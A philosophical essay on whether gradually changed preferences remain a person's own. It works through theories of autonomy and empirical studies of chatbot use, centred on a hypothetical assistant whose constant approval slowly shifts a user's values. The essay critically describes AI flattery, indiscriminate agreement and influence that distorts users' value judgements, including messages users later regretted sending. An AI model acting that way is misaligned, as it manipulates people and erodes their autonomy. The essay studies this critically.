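The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which someone else produces both a person's preference and her endorsement of it. Killmister retells it in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and has given up most other interests for it. Her colleague Beth works shorter hours because she values a rounded life. The dean wants Beth to be more productive and arranges for someone to secretly alter her brain so that she has exactly Ann's values. Beth now works all hours and wholeheartedly approves of doing so.

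Ann and Beth are now psychological twins, so an account based only on their present attitudes has to treat them alike. But most people would say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't.

Frankfurt seems willing to accept that the twins don't differ. He wrote that someone else may be responsible for the fact that a person has free will. Other structural theorists look for a present difference, for instance by arguing that a manipulated person can't reflect critically on the new values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a manipulator can leave that ability alone. The manipulator only has to make the new values so central that Beth judges everything else by them and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves.

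Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody chooses the character they start life with. If people could never act freely from a character they hadn't controlled, no one could become free. Cyr draws on a Greg Egan story in which doctors repair a man's brain with a network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. The man can then adjust his tastes with a kind of slider, and he worries that his choices aren't really his. He eventually decides that everyone makes a life out of what they inherit, and that he only had to face this more directly than most.

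This is a good argument against requiring people to have made their own characters, but a weaker defence of replacing a character that someone already has. Beth had values she could have used to assess the dean's plan, and the dean bypassed them. A historical theorist can object to that without claiming that anyone is self-made. Frankfurt could still say that we can now ask only the new Beth, and that if we refuse to treat her values as hers, we leave her with hardly any.

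Ana's case is also much less dramatic than Beth's. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a milder example from Mele, in which Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. He gets a few resistible urges a day and sometimes gives in. A manipulator then uses subliminal messages to cause about one more urge a day, and Carl gives in to these about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the messages caused that particular urge.

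A single approving reply from Ana's assistant is like one of Carl's extra urges, since she could easily ignore it. But Carl keeps his resolution, so he always has a reason to resist. Over three years, the replies could wear away Ana's wish to see her friends, which was her reason for resisting them. So even if each small influence is harmless, all of them together may not be.

### Christman's first test

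John Christman proposed that whether a desire is someone's own depends on how it developed. *The concept of autonomy* (Jennings, 1996) describes one of Christman's examples, a woman who comes back from a religious cult mindlessly repeating its creed. She may endorse her new desires completely. Christman thinks we are bothered by how she acquired them, since other people hold equally strange beliefs and we don't doubt that those beliefs are their own.

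Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, set three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticising them. A person P is autonomous with respect to a desire D if:

1. P paid attention to how D was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if P had paid attention.
2. Factors that inhibit self-reflection did not influence this lack of resistance, or would not have done so.
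3. P's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The rationality requirement is deliberately modest. It excludes people who act on obvious inconsistencies that they could easily notice, but not people who are missing facts. Ana could meet the requirement even if she wrongly believed that her friends find her tiring. Christman worried that a stricter standard would confuse governing oneself with being clever. He also cited Isaiah Berlin's warning that rulers can bully people in the name of their "real" selves.

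Christman also answers the regress. If someone appraises a desire's history with enough self-awareness and minimal rationality, that appraisal counts without further approval. These requirements prevent the cult from passing the test just by making its convert grateful for her conversion. But they work only if we can say what inhibits reflection, and Christman says little about that.

Christman argues that for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. A smoker, for example, might choose hypnosis to quit. He therefore does not simply ban certain methods. Killmister finds this hard to reconcile with Christman's condition on inhibiting factors, which is supposed to hold whatever the person thinks of the process.

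### Losing control of a desire later

Mele objected that a person can lose control of a desire even if it has a good history. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience first-hand. Her craving develops just as she planned. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges it best to get rid of the craving at once, but she can't.

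Christman's 1991 conditions concern only how the craving developed, so Alice would remain autonomous with respect to it. Mele thinks she plainly isn't. He distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to have it autonomously, and being autonomous in how it affects what one does. For continuing to have it, he proposed a further requirement. A person who has a desire D throughout a period t has it autonomously only if either

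- they can shed D during t, or
- they can't, but they also don't rationally judge it best to shed D during t.

Suppose that in History C, Ana decides in the fourth year that she wants her old evenings back. She arranges to see her friends, but every night she longs for the assistant and can't get rid of the longing, even though it formed through months of honest thought. Mele's requirement explains what has gone wrong, but it does not count against Ana in the third year of any of the histories, because she was content then and had no wish to change.

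Mele also disputed Christman's treatment of irresistible desires. Christman had argued that they threaten autonomy only when they conflict with a person's other desires. A sprinter may be unable to resist running when the starting pistol goes off, but she came to run. Mele imagines that a shout from the crowd gives her a brief, weak desire to stay put, but she has a policy of ignoring such shouts because spectators have played pranks before. Her desires now conflict, yet she still seems autonomous in running. She might not be if she judged it best to stop and couldn't.

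In a 1995 book, Mele dropped the requirement about shedding and explained differently what is wrong with Beth's new values. She acquired them in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and she is practically unable to shed them. She didn't arrange this herself, and she had no earlier attitudes that would have supported it. Mele says a person has an attitude authentically only if they did not come to be stuck with it in this way.

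Ana probably isn't stuck with her preference in that sense, even in History B. She could think about the assistant's replies, and she already liked some quiet evenings. She might also be able to change back, though nobody has tested this. That doesn't prove the preference is her own, because Mele's condition rules out only one way a preference can fail to be someone's own.

### From resistance to alienation

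In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman admits two remaining problems with his own test. First, what someone would have done if they had paid attention may depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, people can dislike how they acquired something and still be glad to have it. Christman's example is a person who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods their teacher used. They might well have resisted the lessons as a child.

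His later version therefore depends on how the person regards the trait in light of its history. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a committed revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her years ago, which she had forgotten. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, the devotion isn't autonomous. By contrast, someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the person they became.

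Christman gave the fullest statement of the test in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes. The test applies to a person's basic values and commitments. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value and have a general capacity for critical reflection. They must also be someone who would not be alienated from the value if they reflected on it at length, without distortion, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate account of how it arose.

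In the book's terms, a person is alienated from a value when they feel and judge that it can't be part of an acceptable story of their life, feel constrained by it, and want to repudiate it. Having mixed feelings about the value is not enough. The earlier essay adds that people must be able to alter the traits they are alienated from, which deals with cases like Alice's.

Weimer suspects that this test still can't distinguish between the psychological twins, because a person's reaction to their history depends on their present psychology. If the dean has made Beth value productivity highly enough, she may be grateful when she learns what he did. Although the test takes her past into account, she judges that past by the values it gave her. A slow change in Ana's standards would raise the same problem.

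This matters less if the influence changed only part of the person. Killmister argues that a partly indoctrinated person can compare the new values with everything else she believes and cares about. If she can reconcile them, they have plausibly become hers. If the indoctrination was total, we must either accept that the new values now make up the self or look for a true self underneath, and Killmister doubts there is one. Ana still has most of her old values, such as honesty and loyalty, and she could use them to question her evenings with the assistant.

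### Is the absence of alienation enough?

Christman moved away from identification because the word is ambiguous. If it means admitting that a trait is part of oneself, addicts can identify with their addictions. If it means wholehearted approval, hardly anyone identifies with all of their traits. Quante replies that Christman makes the same mistake in reverse, by contrasting wholehearted approval with deep alienation and neglecting what lies between them. Quante separates six possible results of reflection, which Ana might express as follows:

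| Result of reflection | What Ana might say about staying in |
|---|---|
| Wholehearted endorsement | "This is exactly how I want to live." |
| Ordinary endorsement | "On the whole I'm glad I changed, though I have some regrets." |
| Neutral judgement | "It isn't good or bad, just how I spend my evenings." |
| Suspended judgement | "I haven't made up my mind about it." |
| Ordinary rejection | "I wish I weren't like this." |
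| Deep rejection | "I can't live with having become this person." |

If only deep rejection counts against a preference, the test is very easy to pass. Ana could wish she didn't have her preference and still count as autonomous with respect to it. If ordinary rejection counts as well, the test is almost as demanding as the one Christman wanted to replace. Quante concludes that we could just as well keep identification and allow for degrees of it.

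Quante also doubts that the result of reflection should decide the matter. When Ana judges one of her own traits to be bad, she is exercising autonomy. Deep rejection is incompatible with autonomy because it can leave a person unable to act, not because the verdict is negative. Quante thinks the capacity for critical self-evaluation is what matters. That seems too generous, because the unwilling addict may have this capacity and use it constantly, and it doesn't help him. Christman also makes this point, and adds that the capacity means little if a person never uses it and would reject their own motives if they did.

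Quante proposes a more practical approach, which is to presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a specific reason for doubt. Ana's sister would then need more than a general suspicion of chatbots to question Ana's autonomy, but evidence about how the developers trained the assistant might be enough. This is a sensible way to treat Ana, though her sister would still need a test like Christman's to decide whether the challenge succeeds.

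Christman's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the test is too weak for another reason. The test depends on how a person would feel if they reflected, so someone who has never wondered how to live could count as fully autonomous. The reviewer argues that autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. Otherwise, other people can decide that someone would approve of their own life, which fits badly with Christman's aim of letting people speak for themselves.

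Requiring people to reflect also has costs, as Christman acknowledges. If your spouse announced at breakfast that she had been reconsidering her commitment to you, you might be shaken even if she had decided that she was more committed than ever. Reflection can also mislead. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude reflects on his feelings for his cousin and concludes that they are only friendly concern, although he is obviously in love with her.

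So it would be too much to ask people to review every attachment. But the reviewer's objection has some merit when someone has left a large change unexamined for years. If Ana has never thought about why she stopped painting, her sister can only guess what she would say, and the guess may reflect the sister's own views more than Ana's.

### Applying the tests to Ana

Christman's later test concerns basic values, so it fits Ana's attachment to painting and her friends better than it fits a choice about one evening. The table applies the conditions from both versions of the test to the whole change in Histories B and C.

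| Condition | History B: approval | History C: arguments |
|---|---|---|
| She did not resist the change, or would not have if she had noticed it (1991) | Plausibly met, since each evening seemed reasonable | Met, because she followed the change as it happened |
| Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception (1991) | Plausibly met, unless she was avoiding an awkward thought | Plausibly met |
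| She can act on her values and reflect on them (2009) | Met | Met |
| She would not be alienated if she knew the history (2009) | Uncertain | Probably met |
| Nothing inhibits or distorts her reflection (both) | Disputed | Probably met |

If Ana would be horrified to learn how the developers had trained the assistant, her preference in History B fails the later test. How real users react to such discoveries is an empirical question. If she would instead shrug and say that the evenings suit her, she passes every condition unless something has distorted her judgement. The same doubt affects the 1991 test, because her failure to resist counts for little if the approval kept her from thinking. The result therefore depends on whether years of approval inhibit reflection.

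Christman's own examples don't settle this. Killmister lists uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education, and notes that Christman also mentions manipulation without defining it. Ana isn't drugged or enraged, and she can think as clearly as ever. Her situation is closer to another of Christman's examples, an education that gives a person very little chance to raise questions. Whenever she wondered whether to go to a dinner, the assistant reassured her before she had thought about it for long. But she also has a sister and colleagues who might have raised questions. There is a stronger case for calling the assistant's approval an inhibiting factor if she talked about such things only with the assistant.

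Christman also describes distorting factors as ones that guarantee a particular result. Indiscriminate approval doesn't quite do that, since the assistant would have praised Ana for going out too. It confirmed whatever she was inclined to do when she opened the app, which on tired evenings was to stay in. This is still a defect, because she learns nothing by checking her inclination with an assistant that always agrees. If Ana approves of her evenings only when she talks them over with the assistant, she hasn't met Christman's requirement that reflection hold up in a variety of conditions.

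But kind friends also take our side, and if ordinary encouragement inhibited reflection, few preferences would pass the test. In his book, Christman avoids this problem by counting only factors that "we independently know" prevent minimal self-understanding. We can't count approval as one of them just because we dislike how Ana has turned out. We would need evidence that long exposure to approval makes people worse at understanding themselves, and the studies so far are too short to show this.

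The answer may also be a matter of degree. Christman wanted a fixed threshold for normal autonomy, but Jennings thinks autonomy comes in degrees, since a person in psychotherapy can become more autonomous without crossing a threshold. Killmister likewise recommends asking how autonomous someone is. On this view, Ana's preference in History B could be less fully her own than the same preference in History C, even though she endorses it equally in both. That fits the common reaction to the two histories better than calling one preference hers and the other not. It leaves a practical problem, because Ana's sister must still either respect her decision or interfere with it.

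### The preferences nobody could review

Childhood is a problem for historical accounts because small children acquire values before they can assess them, and as adults they use those values to assess everything else. Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, argues that if a desire is one's own only after a process of deliberation, that deliberation must have been one's own too, which would require an earlier process. Nobody's past is long enough to contain the endless series of earlier processes this would require.

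Christman avoids part of the problem because he allows the review to be hypothetical and to come later. A child doesn't have to approve of learning to share, as long as the adult she becomes would not be alienated from caring about other people if she thought about how she learned it. But she would judge her upbringing by standards it gave her, so his answer again depends on whether the upbringing left her able to question it.

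Mele counts a young child's capacities for self-control as bypassed if they haven't developed yet. He avoids condemning all early education by adding that the child must also end up practically unable to shed the attitude. In one of his examples, parents describe hell so vividly that their child can never afterwards question their religion. Even an attitude that can't be shed may be acceptable if other attitudes support it and the person didn't get stuck with those in the same way.

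Killmister thinks Mele's theory still counts too many people as lacking autonomy. Suppose Julie's parents taught her early on that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. As an adult, she examines the idea and finds it reasonable. But her parents also taught her to care about reasons and evidence before she could assess that lesson, and she can't stop caring about them now. If that attitude is suspect, so is every judgement she bases on it, and the theory would count her as lacking autonomy because she uses her ability to think.

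The philosopher Sarah Buss avoids the regress by not requiring people to approve of anything. As Taylor explains, she holds that people fail to act autonomously only when symptoms or elements of human malfunctioning decisively influence their intentions. Learning to care about evidence is hardly a malfunction, so Julie would count as autonomous. Ana's case would depend on whether relying on an assistant for company is a malfunction, which is hard to decide without a view about how people ought to live. Taylor thinks the theory also needs an account of how autonomy develops.

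These difficulties show that a preference can be someone's own even if they never had a chance to review it as it formed. That gives History B only limited support, because Ana was an adult when she started using the assistant and, unlike a small child, already had standards she could have used to question the change.

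## Who should judge a change so gradual that the person's standards change with it?

Those standards help Ana only while she still has them. A test based on what she would say on reflection relies on her judgment, which three years of small changes may also have altered. The dean changed Beth's standards all at once, so there were only two versions of Beth, one before the change and one after. When the change is slow, there are many versions of Ana to ask, and they may disagree.

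### Six small steps

Suppose Ana rates the importance of her friends at 9 out of 10 when she first opens the app. A shift of one point from her current rating always seems fine to her, but if asked at the start, she would have rejected ending up below 6. Her rating then falls by one point every six months, and after three years it is 3.

Ana accepts each of the six steps when she takes it. The fourth takes her from 6 to 5, which is past her original limit. If she still held to that limit, she would object then. The difficulty arises if the limit also moves, as it does in the table, where it is always three points below her current rating.

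| Steps taken | Ana's rating | Lowest rating she would accept | Would she accept ending at 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | No |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

This can happen even if Ana is rational. She only has to compare each new position with the last one instead of the first. Six small steps could also take her back up from 3 to 9, and she would accept all of those too. So we can't tell which rating is really hers from the fact that she accepted every step.

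Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, calls the general difficulty the problem of the fractured self, but doesn't offer a solution. What people endorse on reflection depends partly on their preferences, which can change, so theories of autonomy based on endorsement need a rule for when the person must endorse a preference. If they only have to endorse it while they have it, an addict can count as autonomous. If they have to endorse it earlier, many people who have been changed by a major experience won't.

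### Before and after

The Ana who gave her friends a rating of 9 had never used the assistant, so it can't have shaped her judgment. But if we let her decide, she will also reject a lot of ordinary growth. Pettigrew imagines someone with close friends and volunteer work who would rather not adopt a child, but who would love the child and prefer being a parent if they did adopt. They don't now endorse the preferences they would have as a parent. It would be strange to tell a contented parent that their love isn't their own because they once wanted a different life.

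Pettigrew finds a similar fault in resolute choice, a theory on which people pick the plan that best serves their present preferences and then stick to it. This works well for someone who intends to spend five minutes on social media and will be tempted to stay for thirty. But someone who made such a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and Pettigrew sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control.

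Ana at the start may also know too little about the life she is rejecting. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her main example is becoming a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, others reply that people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand, for instance by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Ana had spent evenings at home before, but she had never cared so little about her friends, so her limit of 6 was partly a guess.

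A person's earlier view can still be useful as a warning about what causes a change. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens. It seems too much to ask her to treat her older husband as a stranger, but the young man may well be right that money is a bad reason to give up socialism. Similarly, Ana at the start might have no right to decide how much she will care about her friends in three years, but she might have a good point if she says that she doesn't want to care less just because an app kept agreeing with her.

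By the time Ana reaches 3, she knows what her new life is like and has to live it, so overruling her for the sake of her earlier self seems harsh. Families face this problem when a relative with dementia wants something different from what they once asked for. If dementia has made someone a different person, holding them to their old wishes is like holding them to a stranger's.

However, the final Ana may approve of her preference only because of the shaping. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would be better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The new parent loves the child so much that they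 are glad of the pressure, even after learning exactly what the government did. Christman's later test could go wrong in the same way.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people may be happy with their choice either way. If the assistant had spent three years urging Ana to ring her friends, she might now be just as glad of the result. So her approval of staying in is poor evidence that it was the better outcome.

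Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have doesn't help much. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) mentions a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy, and he seems to have approved of who he had become. When asking whether he was right to have the child, Ullmann-Margalit raises further questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Pettigrew notes more generally that people's preferences about their preferences often change along with the preferences themselves.

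### Every self along the way

We could also consult all seven Anas, but the result depends on what we ask them. If we ask each one whether the next step is acceptable, they all say yes, and Ana ends up at 3. If we ask whether ending up at 3 is acceptable, three say no and four say yes. Requiring unanimity gives the starting Ana her veto back. A majority vote approves the change, but the longer Ana stays at 3, the more later selves there are to vote for it, so an influence could gain approval just by lasting long enough.

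In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes a weighted average of scores from the person's selves at different times. Each self scores the person's whole life, and whoever is deciding gives each self a weight. People may give their present self more weight than the others, but they normally owe every self some weight. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after it happens.

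Pettigrew illustrates this with two cases in which the present self has three-quarters of the weight and the future self has a quarter. Someone who stays childless keeps their present scores.

| | Present self's score: childless | Present self's score: parent | Future parent's score: childless | Future parent's score: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |

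The nudge is not legitimate for the unhappy parent, because before the choice parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying childless is worth 120. The average for parenthood is lower because becoming a parent makes this person value their life far less. The nudge would pass if we only asked which option they prefer, since they prefer parenthood both before and after.

The case of the happy parent is more troubling. This person prefers to stay childless, and Pettigrew first presents a nudge towards adoption as clearly illegitimate. But parenthood is now worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying childless, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge after all. With these scores, parenthood comes out higher whenever the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. So someone who could make Ana want the assistant intensely enough could outweigh almost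 any objection she had at the start.

One could give less weight to selves that manipulation produced, much as Pettigrew allows people to ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But this requires knowing which changes were manipulation before we consult the selves, and we consult them partly to find that out.

It is also unclear how to compare the scores. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains that another person's score for an outcome means nothing to us unless we can match at least two points on their scale with two on ours, just as we need two fixed points to convert between temperature scales. Villiger doubts that such matching points exist between people, and they may not exist between Ana in her first year and Ana in her third. Pettigrew has suggested a way to match the scales, but it is an open question whether any such method works. Paul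 separately objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people.

### An idealised judge

Thaler and Sunstein put conditions on the person's own judgement. In Pettigrew's version of their test, the person has all the relevant evidence and unlimited time to think, and makes no errors of reasoning. This works well if Ana is tired or wrongly believes that her friends find her dull, but not if what she cares about has changed. Given the same facts and perfect logic, the Ana at 9 and the Ana at 3 may still disagree, and we would then have to choose between two idealised Anas.

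Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a man pays £140 a month into his pension and refuses to raise it to £200 because he cares much less about his retirement than about the present. His idealised self will want to save more if we call this irrational, but may not if we don't. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, provided it doesn't rest on misleading evidence.

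Relying on a person's own idealised judgement protects them from officials who think they know better, but a slow influence can also change their view of what is rational. Ana may have come to think that relief is a good enough reason to cancel a dinner. An idealised Ana who keeps this standard will approve of cancelling. If we remove the standard, she may disapprove, but her disapproval will partly reflect our own judgement.

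### Judging the steps

Perhaps we should look at how each Ana turned into the next, instead of trying to find the right Ana to judge the change. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work at coming to value something. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, discusses Callard's example of a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would turn down an easy way to get a good grade if it didn't also help her appreciate the music.

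Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic". They rest partly on what appeals to her now and partly on a value she only dimly understands and hopes to understand better. People who act on such reasons can outgrow their earlier standards without seeing the change as something that merely happened to them. In History B, however, Ana never set out to appreciate evenings at home, and she didn't notice that she was coming to prefer them.

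But we can't require aspiration for every change. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes someone who gets up early to exercise because no other time is free. She starts waking early on other days too, finds she gets more done, and is surprised when somebody calls her a morning person. She didn't aspire to become one, but it would be odd to say the preference isn't hers. Thomason also points out that people trying to like yoga may not know whether they are starting to enjoy it or only telling themselves they are. Even in History C, Ana weighed arguments rather than working towards a value she had glimpsed.

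Katsafanas doubts that such changes need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running and trained himself to love it. At first he had just enough reason to run, and he gained more as it became easier and he noticed pleasures he had missed, so running was rational for him at every moment.

Ana's choice to stay in could also be rational every evening, because going out is harder once she is out of practice. But the runner's preference changed because the runner gained an ability and noticed more about running, while Ana's may have changed because she lost an ability and, with an assistant that always agreed with her, noticed less about what her friends gave her.

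I think this comparison is more informative than asking any one version of Ana, but it relies on a view about which abilities are worth keeping. Callard also relies on a view about value. According to Hartman's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiration has to aim at something good.

Looking at steps one at a time can also miss a fault spread thinly across all of them. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time looks normal on any single toss, but 1,000 tosses will give about 550 heads. A fair coin would give at least that many in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 1,000 tosses. Similarly, an assistant's slight tendency to approve of staying in for the evening might be detectable over three years of replies, though not in any single one.

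### Slowness and records

Slowness alone doesn't make a change bad. Two people may have coffee, then dinner, fall in love, and decades later find that the relationship has changed nearly everything they care about. Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions through small steps, such as living together before marrying, because they make it easier to turn back. The dean's sudden alteration of Beth is surely worse than most slow changes.

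Slowness mainly makes a change harder to notice. Ana had six chances to stop, but she could use them only if she noticed how far she had come and why. Slowness becomes part of the wrong when someone uses it to get around a refusal. If a salesman knows that Ana would never agree to drop from 9 to 3, and leads her down one point at a time for that reason, he exploits the way she judges small changes. Nobody did this in History B, so the slowness there only concealed the effect of the approval.

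Because the change was gradual, Ana also had no moment of choice. Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Ana might have said yes, but nobody asked her, and no single evening seemed important enough for her to ask herself.

A record of her earlier views could create such a moment. Suppose she writes down her rating of 9 and her limit of 6 on the first day, and rereads the note every six months. At the fourth step she would see that she has passed her limit. She could then decide that the limit was a mistake, or call a friend.

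Ana's note would leave all her options open, so it avoids a dispute about whether binding a later self reduces autonomy. Pettigrew discusses people who bind their later selves, for instance with an app that logs them off social media after five minutes. The app takes away an option, which reduces the later self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, using the app may be a way of directing one's own life.

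It would be more useful if she also wrote down which causes of change she would accept. She might be happy to see less of her friends because she had fallen in love or taken up the cello, but not because ringing them had become tiring. If she wrote down only a number, her later self would have to guess which causes she would have accepted, and might guess in favour of whatever had caused the change.

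A record of Ana's earlier views also has weaknesses. A rating of 9 may not mean the same to her in three years, and a system that kept reminding her of it could hold her to a view she had good reason to outgrow. If the assistant keeps the record, it also controls when she sees it and how it describes the change, so a diary or a friend would be safer. Ana also has to read the record with the standards she has by then. At the fourth step, when she still rates her friends at 5, she may care enough to ask what happened, but once her rating has fallen to 3, she might wonder why she had been so worried.

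## Would people reject the influence if they saw it?

Christman, Bruckner and Colburn all consider what happens to a preference once the person knows how it arose, so Ana's reaction would matter to them if she kept a record and read it. Nobody has yet shown people a full account of how an assistant changed what they want over several years. But researchers have shown chatbot users charts of their own past requests and searched real conversations for signs of regret.

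### Showing people their own requests

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a language model as an "oracle", meaning an authority on subjective personal questions. Whatever the topic, a request counts as oracle use if the person asks the model to supply an interpretation, verdict, decision or wording rather than to help work it out.

| Task | Oracle use | Not oracle use |
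|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
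| Writing | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Can you make my email more concise" |

A language model sorted the messages. On a test sample with nine categories to choose from, it agreed with human experts more than 70% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

The researchers first sorted about 68,000 public prompts, most from ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and 2024 and the rest from a collection made in 2026. Only 18% of the older prompts and 38% of the newer ones fit any of the eight types in the table. Over 90% of requests about understanding someone or judging right and wrong were oracle use, compared with about half of requests about choices and writing. Among the personal questions in the older collection, requests for interpretations and verdicts both became more common over time, but only requests for interpretations also rose as a share of all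 prompts.

It is hard to track how one person changes using public collections like these, so researchers collected chat histories donated by 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The histories contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle use made up a growing share of the donors' personal questions, but the early data are sparse, with 82 messages from three people in the first three months and 23,714 from all 52 in the last period. As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

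Before seeing any results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common use. Their mistakes tended to be flattering. They ranked asking for help weighing a judgement second, but it was second to last in their data. Asking the AI to decide for them was the most common use in the data, though they had ranked it fourth.

They then looked at charts of their use, illustrated with their own messages. Almost all accepted the charts as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" But the group was split on whether anything was wrong:

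| Current use of AI, compared with what the donor would ideally want | Donors (of 52) |
|---|---|
| More than they would like | 23 |
| About right | 25 |
| Less than they would like | 4 |

The researchers asked donors for one change they would make. Nineteen said they would rely on AI less as an oracle, seven wanted to use AI more, and six wanted to change nothing. The paper's summary says that people express dissatisfaction after seeing the analysis, but slightly under half of the donors, 23, did so. Some of the 23 may have been unhappy already, because the paper reports no answers to the question about ideal use from before donors saw the charts.

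The donors judged a habit, but Christman's test applies to the values the habit leads a person to hold. Someone can wish she asked a chatbot to make fewer decisions and still be glad of the career she chose with its help. Ana might likewise say that she talks to the assistant too much but doesn't miss her friends' dinners.

The charts also covered only what the donors had asked, not how the assistant had replied or how its developers had trained it. This may be why many donors looked for the cause in themselves. Of the 19 who planned to cut back, 16 wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by doubting themselves less, and three wanted to change how they talked to the AI.

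But the assistant's behaviour is part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial and found that oracle use made up 5.4% of messages to the AI that agreed with people and 5.5% of messages to the one that challenged them, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. It also rose over the three weeks with the agreeable AI. A donor who learned that the assistant had encouraged the habit might have been angrier with the company or blamed themselves less.

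### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for reactions from people who had not been shown a chart. They call a value judgement distorted if it is not authentic to the person's values. Their example is someone who cares about a forest but, under pressure they don't notice while talking to an AI, decides that economic needs should override protecting it. The person has the facts right, but the judgement no longer reflects what matters to them.

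Because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which exists when users hand their moral judgements to the AI. They counted a case as severe if someone did this systematically, for example by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's own summary, about 1 in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. Claude rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

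People seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The ratings show that the influence was pleasant or seemed useful at the time, but not whether users would have accepted it if they had understood it.

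Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values with Claude's help, typically by sending such a message to a partner, an ex or a relative. One user wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

These reports come from Claude's summaries of groups of conversations, and the quotations in them are illustrative rather than verbatim. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such summaries sometimes "assume the worst".

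Many of the messages had also led to a quarrel or to the other person blocking the sender, so it is hard to know whether people disowned the words because they weren't really theirs or because they didn't work. A message that won someone back could have been just as unlike what its sender would say, but the sender would have had little reason to complain.

In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method detects such a case only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation. People may feel regret without telling Claude, or take years to notice the harm, as some people do after losing themselves in a relationship.

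Some of the rated conversations showed signs of distorted value judgements, and these got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. This is weak evidence that people reject such influence when they see it, because the researchers often identified these cases partly by signs of regret.

### Knowing about the influence and keeping it

People can also see an influence clearly and accept it. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, none of whom had set out to start a romance with a chatbot. One left their religion and attributed this to the companion's influence. Another said their marriage had improved, which was presumably welcome. The paper doesn't report how the first person felt about leaving their religion, but they recognized the influence themselves.

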